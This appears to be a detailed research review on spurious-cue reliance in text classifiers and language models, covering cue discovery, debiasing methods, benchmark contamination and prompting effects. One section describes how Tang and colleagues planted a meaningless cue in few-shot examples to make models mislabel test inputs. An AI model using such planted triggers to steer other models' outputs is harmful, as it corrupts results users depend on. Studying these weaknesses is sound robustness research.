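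Someone has to know the cue to decide which groups to label. UNMASK, a four-stage system that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, is designed to find the cues and produce the group labels without human annotators.

1. **Propose.** The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious cues. It writes each as a line of Python that is true or false for any input, such as a test for whether a comment contains any word from a list. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code does what the description promises, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not.
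2. **Filter.** The system runs every test on the data and keeps the patterns that predict a label. The main measure is the odds ratio, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The association must pass a significance test, corrected for the number of patterns tried, and hold up on data set aside for this purpose. A score that combines the odds ratio, how often the pattern occurs and how often it is right then selects the top ten.
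3. **Verify.** The system first checks whether the trained classifier predicts the associated label too often when the cue is present but wrong. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The Python test confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the original one. The classifier counts as using the cue if its probability for the associated label drops by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
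4. **Balance.** Each verified cue divides the training data by label and by whether the cue is present. The system subsamples these groups to equal size, pools them across cues and passes them to a method such as DFR.

The odds ratio for overlap in the 1,000-pair example is (450/50) ÷ (50/450) = 81. Real cues are much weaker. The three overlap patterns that UNMASK found in MultiNLI have odds ratios between 3.1 and 3.5.

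On CivilComments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, of which 223 remained after checking and removing duplicates. Six of the final ten contain identity terms, and together they cover every identity label except male and female. The others include insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". The test indicated that BERT and RoBERTa both use all ten. The table shows how much removing some of them lowered BERT's predicted probability that a comment was toxic.

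| Cue removed | Fall in the probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 points |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 points |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 points |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 points |
| Frequent "you" | 39.7 points |
| Interjections | 24.3 points |

These effects are several times as large as those for MultiNLI, where the largest was 15 points. Many of the edits removed several cues at once, so each figure is an upper bound. When Ravuru and Srivastava required an edit to remove one cue and keep the others, interjections no longer passed.

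The cue with the largest effect is hard to call spurious, because insulting someone is one of the things that make a comment toxic, much as "amazing" makes a review positive. The edits were meant to leave the comments toxic and did so in 49 of 50 audited cases, so BERT does seem to depend heavily on particular insulting words. But an edit could also make a comment milder but still toxic enough to keep its label, and a good classifier should then become less certain.

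Ravuru and Srivastava have some evidence that the verification stage can avoid flagging legitimate features. They ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, and the filter selected words such as "excellent" and "awful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these patterns had enough examples to test, and the test did not find that BERT relied on any of them. When an edit removed one positive word but kept the review positive, BERT's prediction hardly changed. This control used a single training run.

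A full run of the search on MultiNLI, including the edits, cost about $10 in language-model fees. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b also worked in place of GPT-4o for the first two stages, and eight of its top ten cues matched those found with GPT-4o.

### DFR on comments, product of experts on HANS

Using groups based on UNMASK's nine individually verified cues, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell only from 92.59% to 90.99%. With all ten cues, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.66% to 72.12%. Both worst-group scores are slightly above the 70.1% that DFR reached with human identity labels, though that figure comes from an earlier paper with separate training runs.

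It is less clear how much of the gain comes from having found the right cues. Equal groups also contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and *WILDS* got to 69.2% from that alone, albeit with a different model. Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison doesn't include a model trained on balanced labels only. It does include simpler ways to choose the cues, each followed by DFR on BERT:

| How the cues were chosen | Worst group | Average |
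|---|---|---|
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.80% | 90.44% |
| The same, with UNMASK's statistical filter | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| Language-model proposals without the filter | 65.10% | 89.71% |
| UNMASK | 71.84% | 90.99% |

The top ten single words were all insults and none were identity terms, yet with the filter they produced about 70% of UNMASK's gain. The remaining 3.65 points are probably the best estimate of what the more elaborate search adds. The verification stage has little measurable effect. Dropping the one cue that had failed individual verification changed BERT's score from 70.67% to 71.84%, with a standard deviation of about two points or more across three runs in both cases.

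Ravuru and Srivastava also gave the cues to other methods and tested these methods on both CivilComments and HANS. One variant of product of experts adds per-feature weighting, which gives more weight to examples with rarer combinations of label and cue. LEACE finds the directions in the model's internal representation that encode the cues and projects them out, so that a linear classifier can no longer detect the cues.

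| Method (BERT) | HANS accuracy | CivilComments worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.41% | 58.97% |
| DFR | No gain | 71.84% |
| DFR groups, with the whole model fine-tuned | 56.84% | 67.03% |
| Product of experts | 63.84% | 65.96% |
| Product of experts with per-feature weighting | 64.99% | 64.66% |
| LEACE | 57.34% | 65.41% |
| Just Train Twice | 58.22% | Not run |

The methods rank in nearly the opposite order on HANS, where per-feature weighting does best and DFR, the best method on CivilComments, doesn't help. On MultiNLI's own test data, DFR lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points and its worst-group accuracy from 62.07% to 37.93%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT's frozen representation already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so a new last layer is enough. The cues in MultiNLI involve three labels and the grammar of two sentences, and reweighting the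 existing features may not undo them. This explanation seems plausible, but they did not test it directly.

One study left out Just Train Twice on CivilComments because BERT made errors on only about 3% of the training data, too few for the method's second round of training to work. The method's published score of 69.3% on the same dataset suggests that whether it works on CivilComments depends on how the first model is trained.

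Pre-training also helps with the word-overlap cue in HANS but not with identity terms in CivilComments. With standard training, RoBERTa beats BERT by 22 points on HANS but is 3.3 points worse on CivilComments. A model probably learns a lot about grammar from web text, but it may also learn that certain groups are often mentioned near abuse, though two models are too few to establish this.

The best HANS score, 64.99%, is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes the entailments, which BERT mostly gets right anyway.

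| HANS items | Standard training | Product of experts with per-feature weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Entailments (implied by the other rows) | 99% | 93% |
| Lexical overlap, not entailed | 9.53% | 55.49% |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 1.44% | 19.31% |
| Constituent, not entailed | 5.33% | 34.71% |
| All items | 52.41% | 64.99% |

BERT still gets four out of five subsequence non-entailments wrong after the best available remedy, for example by inferring "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". Ravuru and Srivastava report accuracy on entailments above 97% for every method except LEACE, but their breakdown implies about 93% for this remedy. LEACE got 35.82% of the subsequence non-entailments right, but it cut accuracy on entailments to 72.17% and on MultiNLI by about 15 points.

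### More missed abuse and unstable training

Reducing false alarms can mean missing more toxic comments. With product of experts, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower using UNMASK's cues (65.96%) than using the list of single words (69.34%). The results for the 16 groups explain this difference. Compared with the average of the three simpler searches, UNMASK's cues made the model more accurate on all eight groups of non-toxic comments, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones, by up to 5.9. The model had become less likely to treat an identity term as a sign of toxicity, even in comments that attacked the identity group.

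Average accuracy across all 16 groups was 77.64%, almost the same as the 77.67% from standard training. The method spread the errors more evenly without reducing them. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a forum would rather delete harmless comments about Muslims or leave up abuse of them. Worst-group accuracy counts both errors equally, so it can't be used to decide this.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can also give very different results, so a single run can be misleading. For plain product of experts, accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments was 37%, 51% and 75% in three runs. DFR's original recipe, which uses a penalty that sets many of the last layer's weights to zero, reduced BERT's MultiNLI accuracy from about 85% to 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7%. In the worst run, the weights on four cue features had changed sign. RoBERTa's accuracy stayed within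 0.2 points of 87.4%. Ravuru and Srivastava switched to a gentler penalty for their main results.

UNMASK can also find only cues that a line of code can detect. It can count words or compare lengths, but it can't detect a general tone of sarcasm or a topic without fixed vocabulary. It can't detect an imbalance between the labels either, because that is a property of the dataset and doesn't show up in tests on single comments. This imbalance accounts for most of the problem on CivilComments.

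Finally, a model may lose some useful learned patterns along with the harmful ones. Ravuru and Srivastava used the models they had trained on MultiNLI, without further training, to sort news stories by topic. Product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy from 66.8% to 61.0%, although here too the results varied by several points between runs.

### Other methods without group labels

Several other recent methods work on the model's internal representation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduce one, SCER, in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. SCER computes the average representation of each group. The difference between groups with the same label but different identities gives a spurious direction, and the difference between groups with the same identity but different labels gives a core direction. Training penalises the classifier for relying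 on the spurious direction and rewards it for relying on the core direction. SCER scored 74.0% on the worst group of CivilComments, against 70.6% for Group DRO. Resampling to correct the imbalance between labels, a much simpler method, scored 73.3% in the same comparison, and SCER's advantage over it is within the variation between runs.

SCER needs group labels, but another method can supply them. Park and colleagues used automatically inferred groups for coloured digits, which matched the real groups more than 95% of the time. With UNMASK's cues in place of identity labels, SCER reached 67.06% on CivilComments for BERT, compared with 74.0% with the labels. The two papers trained their models differently, so this drop doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by doing without labels. Before any remedy, Park and colleagues' model had a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, almost five points above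 Ravuru and Srivastava's.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce PRIFT in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*. They describe the suspected cue in ordinary language, and PRIFT turns the description into a point in the model's representation space, which it uses to remove the part of each input's representation that reflects the cue. It can use true group labels or infer the cue without them. They report that PRIFT improves worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by over 20% compared with standard training. If this is a relative gain on a baseline near 58%, it is about 12 points, roughly what DFR achieved with UNMASK's cues, but a gain of over 20 percentage points would put PRIFT well ahead.

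The highest score comes from Li and colleagues, whose method, NSF, needs neither group labels nor a description of the cue. It assumes that the cue has a stronger influence on the representation than the true feature does. An exception to the cue will then lie closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of its own class. For each class k, this splits the examples into exceptions U and the rest V, and the method averages the two sets with equal weight:

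C_k = ½ mean(U) + ½ mean(V).

In the 1,000-pair example, the 50 exceptions in a class would count as much as the 450 pairs that fit the rule. The method then learns to shift and shrink each channel of the representation so that examples move towards C_k. This suppresses channels that vary with the cue. Finally, the method trains a new classifier on equal samples from the two sets. The whole process takes seconds once the original model exists.

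The split works only if the cue is strong enough. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, this requires (2ρ − 1)²B⁴ > 1, where ρ is how often the cue matches the label and B is the strength of the cue's signal relative to the true feature. For a cue that matches 90% of the time, B must be above about 1.12. With a weaker signal, the exceptions stay on their own side of the split, so the method can't find them.

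On CivilComments, NSF reached 79.51% on the worst group and 87.19% on average, with little variation over ten runs. Its worst-group accuracy is more than nine points above the 70.1% of DFR, which also leaves the original network frozen. On MultiNLI, however, NSF's 73.12% is slightly below DFR's 74.7%. Li and colleagues tested the method's individual parts mainly on photographs of birds, so those tests don't explain why it works so much better on comments. A change in the model's overall readiness to call comments toxic is also unlikely to explain the 79.51%. In the *WILDS* results, the model got 72.2% of harmless comments about Black people right and 69.2% of toxic comments about Christians. Making it more or less ready to call comments toxic would have raised one figure and lowered the other, so NSF must have improved both.

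## Question answering: do gains on other datasets show less reliance on cues?

Researchers often judge whether a remedy reduces a model's reliance on spurious cues by whether it raises the model's score on a second dataset for the same task. A higher score is not reliable evidence of this if the second dataset contains the same cues as the first. Two linked studies checked this for extractive question answering, in which a model must copy the answer to a question from a given passage. Most of the models they tested were trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles.

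Take this passage, with the question "Who is the museum's director?"

> Anna Berg founded the museum in 1921. It moved into a former brewery in 1954. Last year Maria Holm, who had spent a decade in Oslo, succeeded Paul Lind as the museum's director.

The answer is Maria Holm. A model that picks the name closest to the words "museum's director" will answer Paul Lind. A model that picks the first entity of the type the question asks for, here a person, will answer Anna Berg. A model that looks for a name in the first two sentences, where answers to human-written questions most often are, will also answer Anna Berg. On an easier passage, such as "The museum's director is Maria Holm", all three rules give the right answer.

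*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compared how much rules based on position, word matching and entity type simplified the learning task. The position rule was the easiest to learn on SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, a dataset of real search queries, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD.

### Scoring reliance on a cue

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, introduced a reliance score that needs no new test items:

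1. For every question in SQuAD's validation set, measure the cue, for example the number of words between the correct answer and the nearest question word.
2. Split the questions at a cut-off into a group where the cue works and a group where it fails.
3. Draw 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group, and find the range that covers the middle 95% of the model's accuracies.
4. Subtract the top of the lower range from the bottom of the higher one. If the ranges overlap, the score is zero.

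Suppose a model gets 84% right (range about 81.5% to 86.5%) when the answer is near a question word and 74% right (range about 71% to 77%) when it is further away. The score is the 4.5-point gap between the two ranges, not the 10-point gap between the accuracies. It is deliberately cautious and misses small effects altogether. For the distance cue, a cut-off of seven words gave the largest score, and 1,651 of the 10,570 validation questions had answers further away than that.

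The two groups contain different questions, so one group may be harder. Mikula and colleagues could compute the same score for humans because three people had answered each validation question. People showed a considerable gap only for answer length, probably because it is harder to decide where a long answer ends. The score should be read alongside accuracy, as should the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

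### Higher scores without less reliance

Mikula and colleagues then applied three remedies to BERT, testing each on six cues, one cue at a time. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. Learned mixin is Clark and colleagues' product of experts with a learned weight for the cue. Confidence regularisation trains the model to imitate a standard model's probabilities, but with less confidence on examples that the cue makes easy. The last two columns below show the average change in F1 on datasets other than SQuAD. F1 gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

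| Remedy | Reliance on the targeted cue | AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA | Without NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Fell for every cue | −0.45 | −0.43 |
| Learned mixin | Fell most on average, but not consistently | −5.31 | −1.05 |
| Confidence regularisation | Inconsistent | +2.33 | +0.56 |

Confidence regularisation was the only remedy that raised the average score on other datasets, but it did not reliably reduce reliance on cues. When it targeted the distance cue, F1 on the other datasets rose by 2.8 points on average, while reliance on the cue rose by 1.1. When it targeted words shared between question and passage, F1 rose by 1.5 points and reliance by 0.9. Most of the gains and losses come from NaturalQuestions (last column). Each result comes from a single training run of a small model, so the exact figures matter less than the general mismatch between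 scores on other datasets and reliance on cues.

The two measures can give different results. For example, suppose the second dataset has 1,000 questions and the cue works on 800 of them.

| Model | Accuracy where the cue works (800) | Accuracy where it fails (200) | Overall accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 40% | 56% | 20 points |
| Better at reading long passages | 70% | 50% | 66% | 20 points |
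| More reliant on the cue | 75% | 30% | 66% | 45 points |
| Less reliant on the cue | 57% | 52% | 56% | 5 points |

The second model gains 10 points while its reliance on the cue stays the same. The third gains just as much by relying on the cue more. A developer trying to remove the cue would want the last model, but its overall accuracy has not changed.

### Which datasets track the known cues

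In a follow-up, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) asked whether scores on other datasets at least rank models correctly by their reliance on cues. They took ten models trained only on SQuAD: five popular public ones and five they trained themselves. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and again by average reliance on five cues: distance from question words, entity type, matching keywords, shared words and answer length. They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy on questions where the cue fails.

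They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The ten models form 45 pairs, and the table also shows how many of these the two rankings put in opposite orders, calculated from the published ranks. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and used SQuAD's validation questions to measure its reliance on cues.

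| Dataset | τ with the reliance ranking | Pairs in opposite order | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 6 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 20 | 3.22% |

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were far worse guides to reliance on these cues than SQuAD's own validation set, which takes no extra work to use. NaturalQuestions, the source of most of the gains and losses in the earlier study, was close to useless. T5-Large ranked first on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, but it lost 4.65% of its accuracy on average where a cue failed, against 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model.

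The advantage of the better datasets is much less certain. TriviaQA beat SQuAD by only two pairs out of 45. The ten models also differ in size and general ability, and a stronger model tends to do better both on new datasets and on questions where a cue fails. TriviaQA tracked some cues much better than others, with a τ of 0.78 for distance from question words but only 0.29 for answer length.

Štefánik and colleagues attribute part of the problem to cues that datasets share. For example, a model trained on NewsQA still relied significantly on some of the cues known from SQuAD, which suggests that those cues also predict answers in NewsQA. The very high figures for TriviaQA and SearchQA could partly have another cause, since those models were tested on unfamiliar questions and their performance may have dropped most on the harder ones.

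However, shared cues don't explain which datasets make bad tests. Training on TriviaQA produced one of the models most reliant on cues, yet TriviaQA was the best of the five datasets for ranking models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect the format of the passages instead. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those in NaturalQuestions contain references, so scores on these two datasets may mostly measure how well a model handles such text. This fits the bad results on both, but the researchers did not test it by removing the markers.

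### Building a sound test

A better test targets a specific cue, using items on which that cue leads to a particular wrong answer. The model's errors are then evidence of which cue it used. In the museum passage, answering "Paul Lind" suggests that the model relied on closeness, while "Anna Berg" suggests entity type or position. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) measures this directly by reporting, alongside ordinary accuracy, the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the one the shortcut gives.

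Each item also needs a matched control, forming a counterfactual pair. The last sentence of the passage could become "Last year Paul Lind retired and Maria Holm, who had spent a decade in Oslo, became the museum's director." The closest name is now the right answer. If a model answers this version correctly but answers the original with "Paul Lind", it very probably relied on closeness. The reliance score has no such control, because it compares different questions.

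Even a matched test can mislead if the model has seen some of the items before. Suppose the training data of the original model in the example above included a quarter of the second dataset, and the model recalls those answers perfectly. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 70% where the cue works and from 40% to 55% where it fails. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, even though the model treats questions it hasn't seen exactly as before.

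Challenge sets are as exposed to contamination as any other public data. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) lists four large collections of training text that contain development or test items from AdversarialQA, a dataset of questions people wrote to fool a model. Developers also train on challenge sets on purpose. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) lists all three parts of AdversarialQA among the training data for T0, so AdversarialQA is not an out-of-distribution test for that model.

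Leakage now varies widely between models and datasets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, let them keep writing after their answer, and counted the other test items they reproduced in full. No model reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA's test items. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, three models reproduced none, while ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4%. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered its score from 98.6% to 14.2%.

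A low count doesn't prove that a test is clean, because this method misses paraphrases, as does searching the training data for matching strings. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes Chinese translations of mathematics test problems that appeared in candidate training data. The translations shared almost no word sequences with the originals but still revealed the answers.

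A model may also know the answer without having seen the test item. In *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) found that several language models did about as well on TriviaQA without the passage as with it. The good result on TriviaQA in the 2025 study may therefore not carry over to large models, which can answer many TriviaQA questions from memory. To keep models from answering from memory, Monteiro and colleagues hired people to write thousands of documents about imaginary people and events. All 18 models tested did worse on questions about these documents than on TriviaQA.

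Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, combined fresh items with a named cue and a control, though for natural language inference. Their premises were mostly sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that they did not test wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MultiNLI or under instructions to avoid its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 items in the MultiNLI style and 148 without the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then deleted words and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

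| Words deleted | Kept on MultiNLI-style items | Kept on cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs, including "not" and "never" | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free items after the nouns were removed. The order reversed in a second test, which removed the negation words, for all seven models that took it. Memorization can't explain these results, because none of the models could have seen the items. But the models also got 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free items right, so the results show that they can use the cues when little else is left, not that they depend on them in normal sentences. The control is also imperfect, because the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

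### What broad tests can add

A test for a known cue can't detect reliance on cues that nobody has identified. Štefánik and colleagues could examine only five cues, all from earlier papers, so a dataset that poorly measures reliance on those five might still reveal some other weakness. Broad out-of-distribution tests are therefore still useful, provided there are several of them.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned seven models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on small samples of SNLI or MultiNLI and tested each on seven other datasets. Every model did badly on at least one. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where chance is 50%. PAWS pairs sentences that have mostly the same words in a different order, so a developer could get a good idea of where to look for the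 cue from the overall scores alone.

Success on one of these datasets did not reliably predict success on the others. Boglioni and colleagues tracked the scores during fine-tuning and removed the part predictable from in-distribution accuracy. The remaining variation on two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

For fake news and sarcasm detection, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) recommends reporting results from an in-distribution test, a test on at least one other dataset, and a test that controls for text length, the spurious cue the paper found.

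## Step-by-step reasoning on inference tests

Most of the remedies so far change a model's training data or its weights. Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the prompt. Writing out the steps should give the model a chance to notice that the doctor receives the money in "The doctor was paid by the actor." In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces reliance on spurious cues, whereas including solved examples in the prompt often makes it worse. Their scores only weakly support the conclusion about chain-of-thought prompting.

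### Six cues and four prompts

Their collection of tests, Shortcut Suite, starts from 3,000 pairs from MultiNLI's development data, with the labels balanced. Six more sets contain one cue each. Three of them come from HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, with 3,000 items for each of its heuristics. For the other three, Yuan and colleagues altered the MultiNLI pairs in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged:

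- **Negation:** they added an obviously true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of the hypothesis.
- **Position:** they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis.
- **Style:** they used a rewriting model to turn the premise into biblical English.

The tests covered GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered under four prompts: one with no examples (zero-shot), one with three random MultiNLI examples (few-shot), and a version of each that also asked for step-by-step analysis. GPT-4 wrote the analyses for the few-shot examples. These models are about three years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but how to interpret the scores still matters.

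### Fewer "entailment" answers

A model can score higher on the HANS non-entailments by interpreting the sentences more accurately, or just by outputting "entailment" less often. The table compares direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning, both without examples in the prompt.

| Model and part of HANS | Entailments | Non-entailments | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, subsequence | 99.7% → 52.5% | 6.0% → 56.8% | 52.9% → 54.7% |
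| LLaMA2-13B, constituent | 95.9% → 53.9% | 0.8% → 41.7% | 48.4% → 47.8% |
| GPT-4, subsequence | 95.8% → 98.0% | 73.5% → 61.3% | 84.7% → 79.7% |
| GPT-4, constituent | 96.7% → 96.0% | 80.0% → 94.0% | 88.4% → 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B, lexical overlap | 53.9% → 76.5% | 96.2% → 94.7% | 75.1% → 85.6% |

With reasoning, LLaMA2-13B gained 51 points on the subsequence non-entailments but could hardly tell them from the entailments. It answered "entailment" on 43.2% of the non-entailments and 52.5% of the entailments, so it had gone from almost always giving the same answer to being close to guessing. GPT-4's improvement on the constituent items is real, since its accuracy on the entailments barely fell. On the subsequence items, however, reasoning made GPT-4 more likely to follow the overlap rule.

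Averaged over all eight models and the three parts of HANS, reasoning raised accuracy on non-entailments by 5.3 points and lowered it on entailments by 3.1. Nearly all of the gain on non-entailments comes from LLaMA2-13B. Without that model, the average gain is 0.1 points, and on the subsequence items five of the remaining seven models got worse.

Results on the three altered MultiNLI sets were similar. Reasoning did improve accuracy there, but it helped about as much on the unaltered pairs, where average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 62.7%. The cues therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as before, with the average gap between unaltered and altered pairs going from 12.4 to 11.5 points for negation, from 8.9 to 8.6 for position and from 6.9 to 7.6 for style.

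One reason step-by-step prompting can fail is that the spurious cue gets into the reasoning itself, so the model only defends the wrong answer at greater length. When Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini-Pro whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "The professor recommended the bankers", it wrote that the two statements were "syntactically identical" and answered "entailment". Another model concluded from "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" that the judge knew the lawyer.

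They also scored the analyses automatically and found that more than half of most models' responses contained a contradiction. This score may not deserve much weight. GPT-4 got all of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right, yet only 11.3% of its analyses of them passed the check. An inference model does the checking, and it may flag correct explanations because explaining a non-entailment usually requires mentioning two statements that don't agree.

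### LLaMA3 and later reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two LLaMA3 models, with mixed results. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy on the subsequence non-entailments from 48.3% to 75.7% but lowered it on the entailments from 88.3% to 46.9%, so the mean dropped from 68.3% to 61.3%. The 70-billion-parameter model benefited more, with its mean over all of HANS rising from 71.0% to 75.1%, although its accuracy on biblical premises fell from 64.0% to 51.7%.

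Current models do much better on ordinary inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight, and each got at least 93% of the intact cue-free pairs right. That result does not show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, and more reasoning doesn't always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on predicting students' grades. Hours of study were a sensible guide, while sleep, physical activity and stress were weaker or misleading ones. Without reasoning, a model gave the misleading features only slightly too much weight. As its reasoning got longer, it gave them more weight and became less accurate.

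That result came from a setting without solved examples, where the model had to rely on its prior expectations. When the models set the length of their own reasoning, most showed a flat or noisy pattern, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse with longer reasoning. These findings are a reason to test newer models with both short and long reasoning, but predicting grades is too different from sentence inference for them to predict performance on HANS.

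### How examples in a prompt plant a cue

The second conclusion, about solved examples, has better support. With three MultiNLI examples in the prompt, five of the eight models got worse at all three kinds of HANS non-entailment.

| Model | Non-entailments without examples | Non-entailments with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8 / 58.3 / 40.2% | 38.7 / 23.3 / 9.3% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 40.7 / 53.8 / 34.9% | 3.6 / 3.1 / 1.6% |
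| ChatGLM3-6B | 41.7 / 25.5 / 14.6% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40.0 / 46.4 / 25.4% | 75.3 / 59.5 / 33.1% |

(The three figures are for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items.)

ChatGLM3's scores of zero probably have little to do with overlap. With the same examples, it scored 35.6% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, where always giving the same answer scores 33.3%, so it seems to have answered "entailment" to nearly everything. LLaMA2-70B still scored 57.8% on the ordinary pairs, which makes the overlap rule a much better explanation of its failure on HANS.

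How could so few examples do this? A prompt with solved examples works like a tiny training set, and a tiny training set can contain a perfect correlation by accident. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, created such correlations on purpose:

1. Choose a meaningless cue, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", and a target label, such as "positive".
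2. Write a prompt with four labelled film reviews, and add the cue to the end of every positive one.
3. Add the same cue to test reviews whose correct label is "negative".
4. Measure how far accuracy falls below the result with the original prompt and reviews.

In the prompt, every review that contains the cue is positive. A model can therefore learn to judge sentiment or learn to associate the added cue with the positive label, and only its results on the test reviews show which it learned. When the cue was a single common word, GPT2-Large's accuracy on one set of reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which is consistent with the model following the cue. The accuracy of the largest model, OPT-13B, fell by 15.6 points on the same test.

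In two controls, adding the cue only to the prompt or only to the test reviews changed accuracy by just a few points, so the damage comes from the connection between the cue in the prompt and the cue in the reviews.

In prompts with eight examples, a cue in one example was enough to mislead the model, and it did more harm than a cue in four. Cues did the most harm at the end of the text. A literary style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked as a cue. Adding more examples reduced the effect, but choosing the examples that gave the best ordinary accuracy did not.

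Tang and colleagues also report that larger models follow planted cues more. The table gives the loss of accuracy for the four OPT models.

| Cue and test | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, film reviews (SST2) | 5.8 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 20.6 |
| Sentence, film reviews (SST2) | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 33.7 |
| Sentence, product reviews | 49.8 | 58.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| Word, finding the director's name | 15.6 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

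The first two rows roughly fit the claim, and the last two contradict it. Their comparison between the two sizes of GPT2 is even weaker evidence, because the smaller one started at about 50% accuracy and often had little to lose. Overall, being larger did not protect these models. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues left out inference tasks because models of that kind handled them badly when given only examples.

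In Shortcut Suite, the LLaMA2 models follow the claimed pattern when the prompt contains examples, with accuracy on the HANS non-entailments falling at each step from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Without examples, accuracy does not fall consistently with size. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, relied least on the overlap rule under every prompt.

Yuan and colleagues chose their three examples at random and planted no cues in them, so accidental correlations are only one possible explanation. The examples may also have led a model to use cues it had learned from MultiNLI-like data in training. The choice of examples clearly matters. GPT-3.5's mean score on HANS was 72.0% with examples from the same cue sets as the test items, 58.8% with MultiNLI examples and 63.0% with none. Yuan and colleagues describe the same-set examples as still worse than no examples, but GPT-3.5 scored higher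 with them on every set except the subsequence and constituent non-entailments.

Adding explanations to the examples can also help, depending on who writes them. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave five models eight solved inference examples, with or without an explanation of each answer.

| Model | HANS, no explanations | Human-written | Written by ChatGPT |
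|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| Llama2 70B | 65.7% | 65.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.4% | 71.0% | 76.0% |

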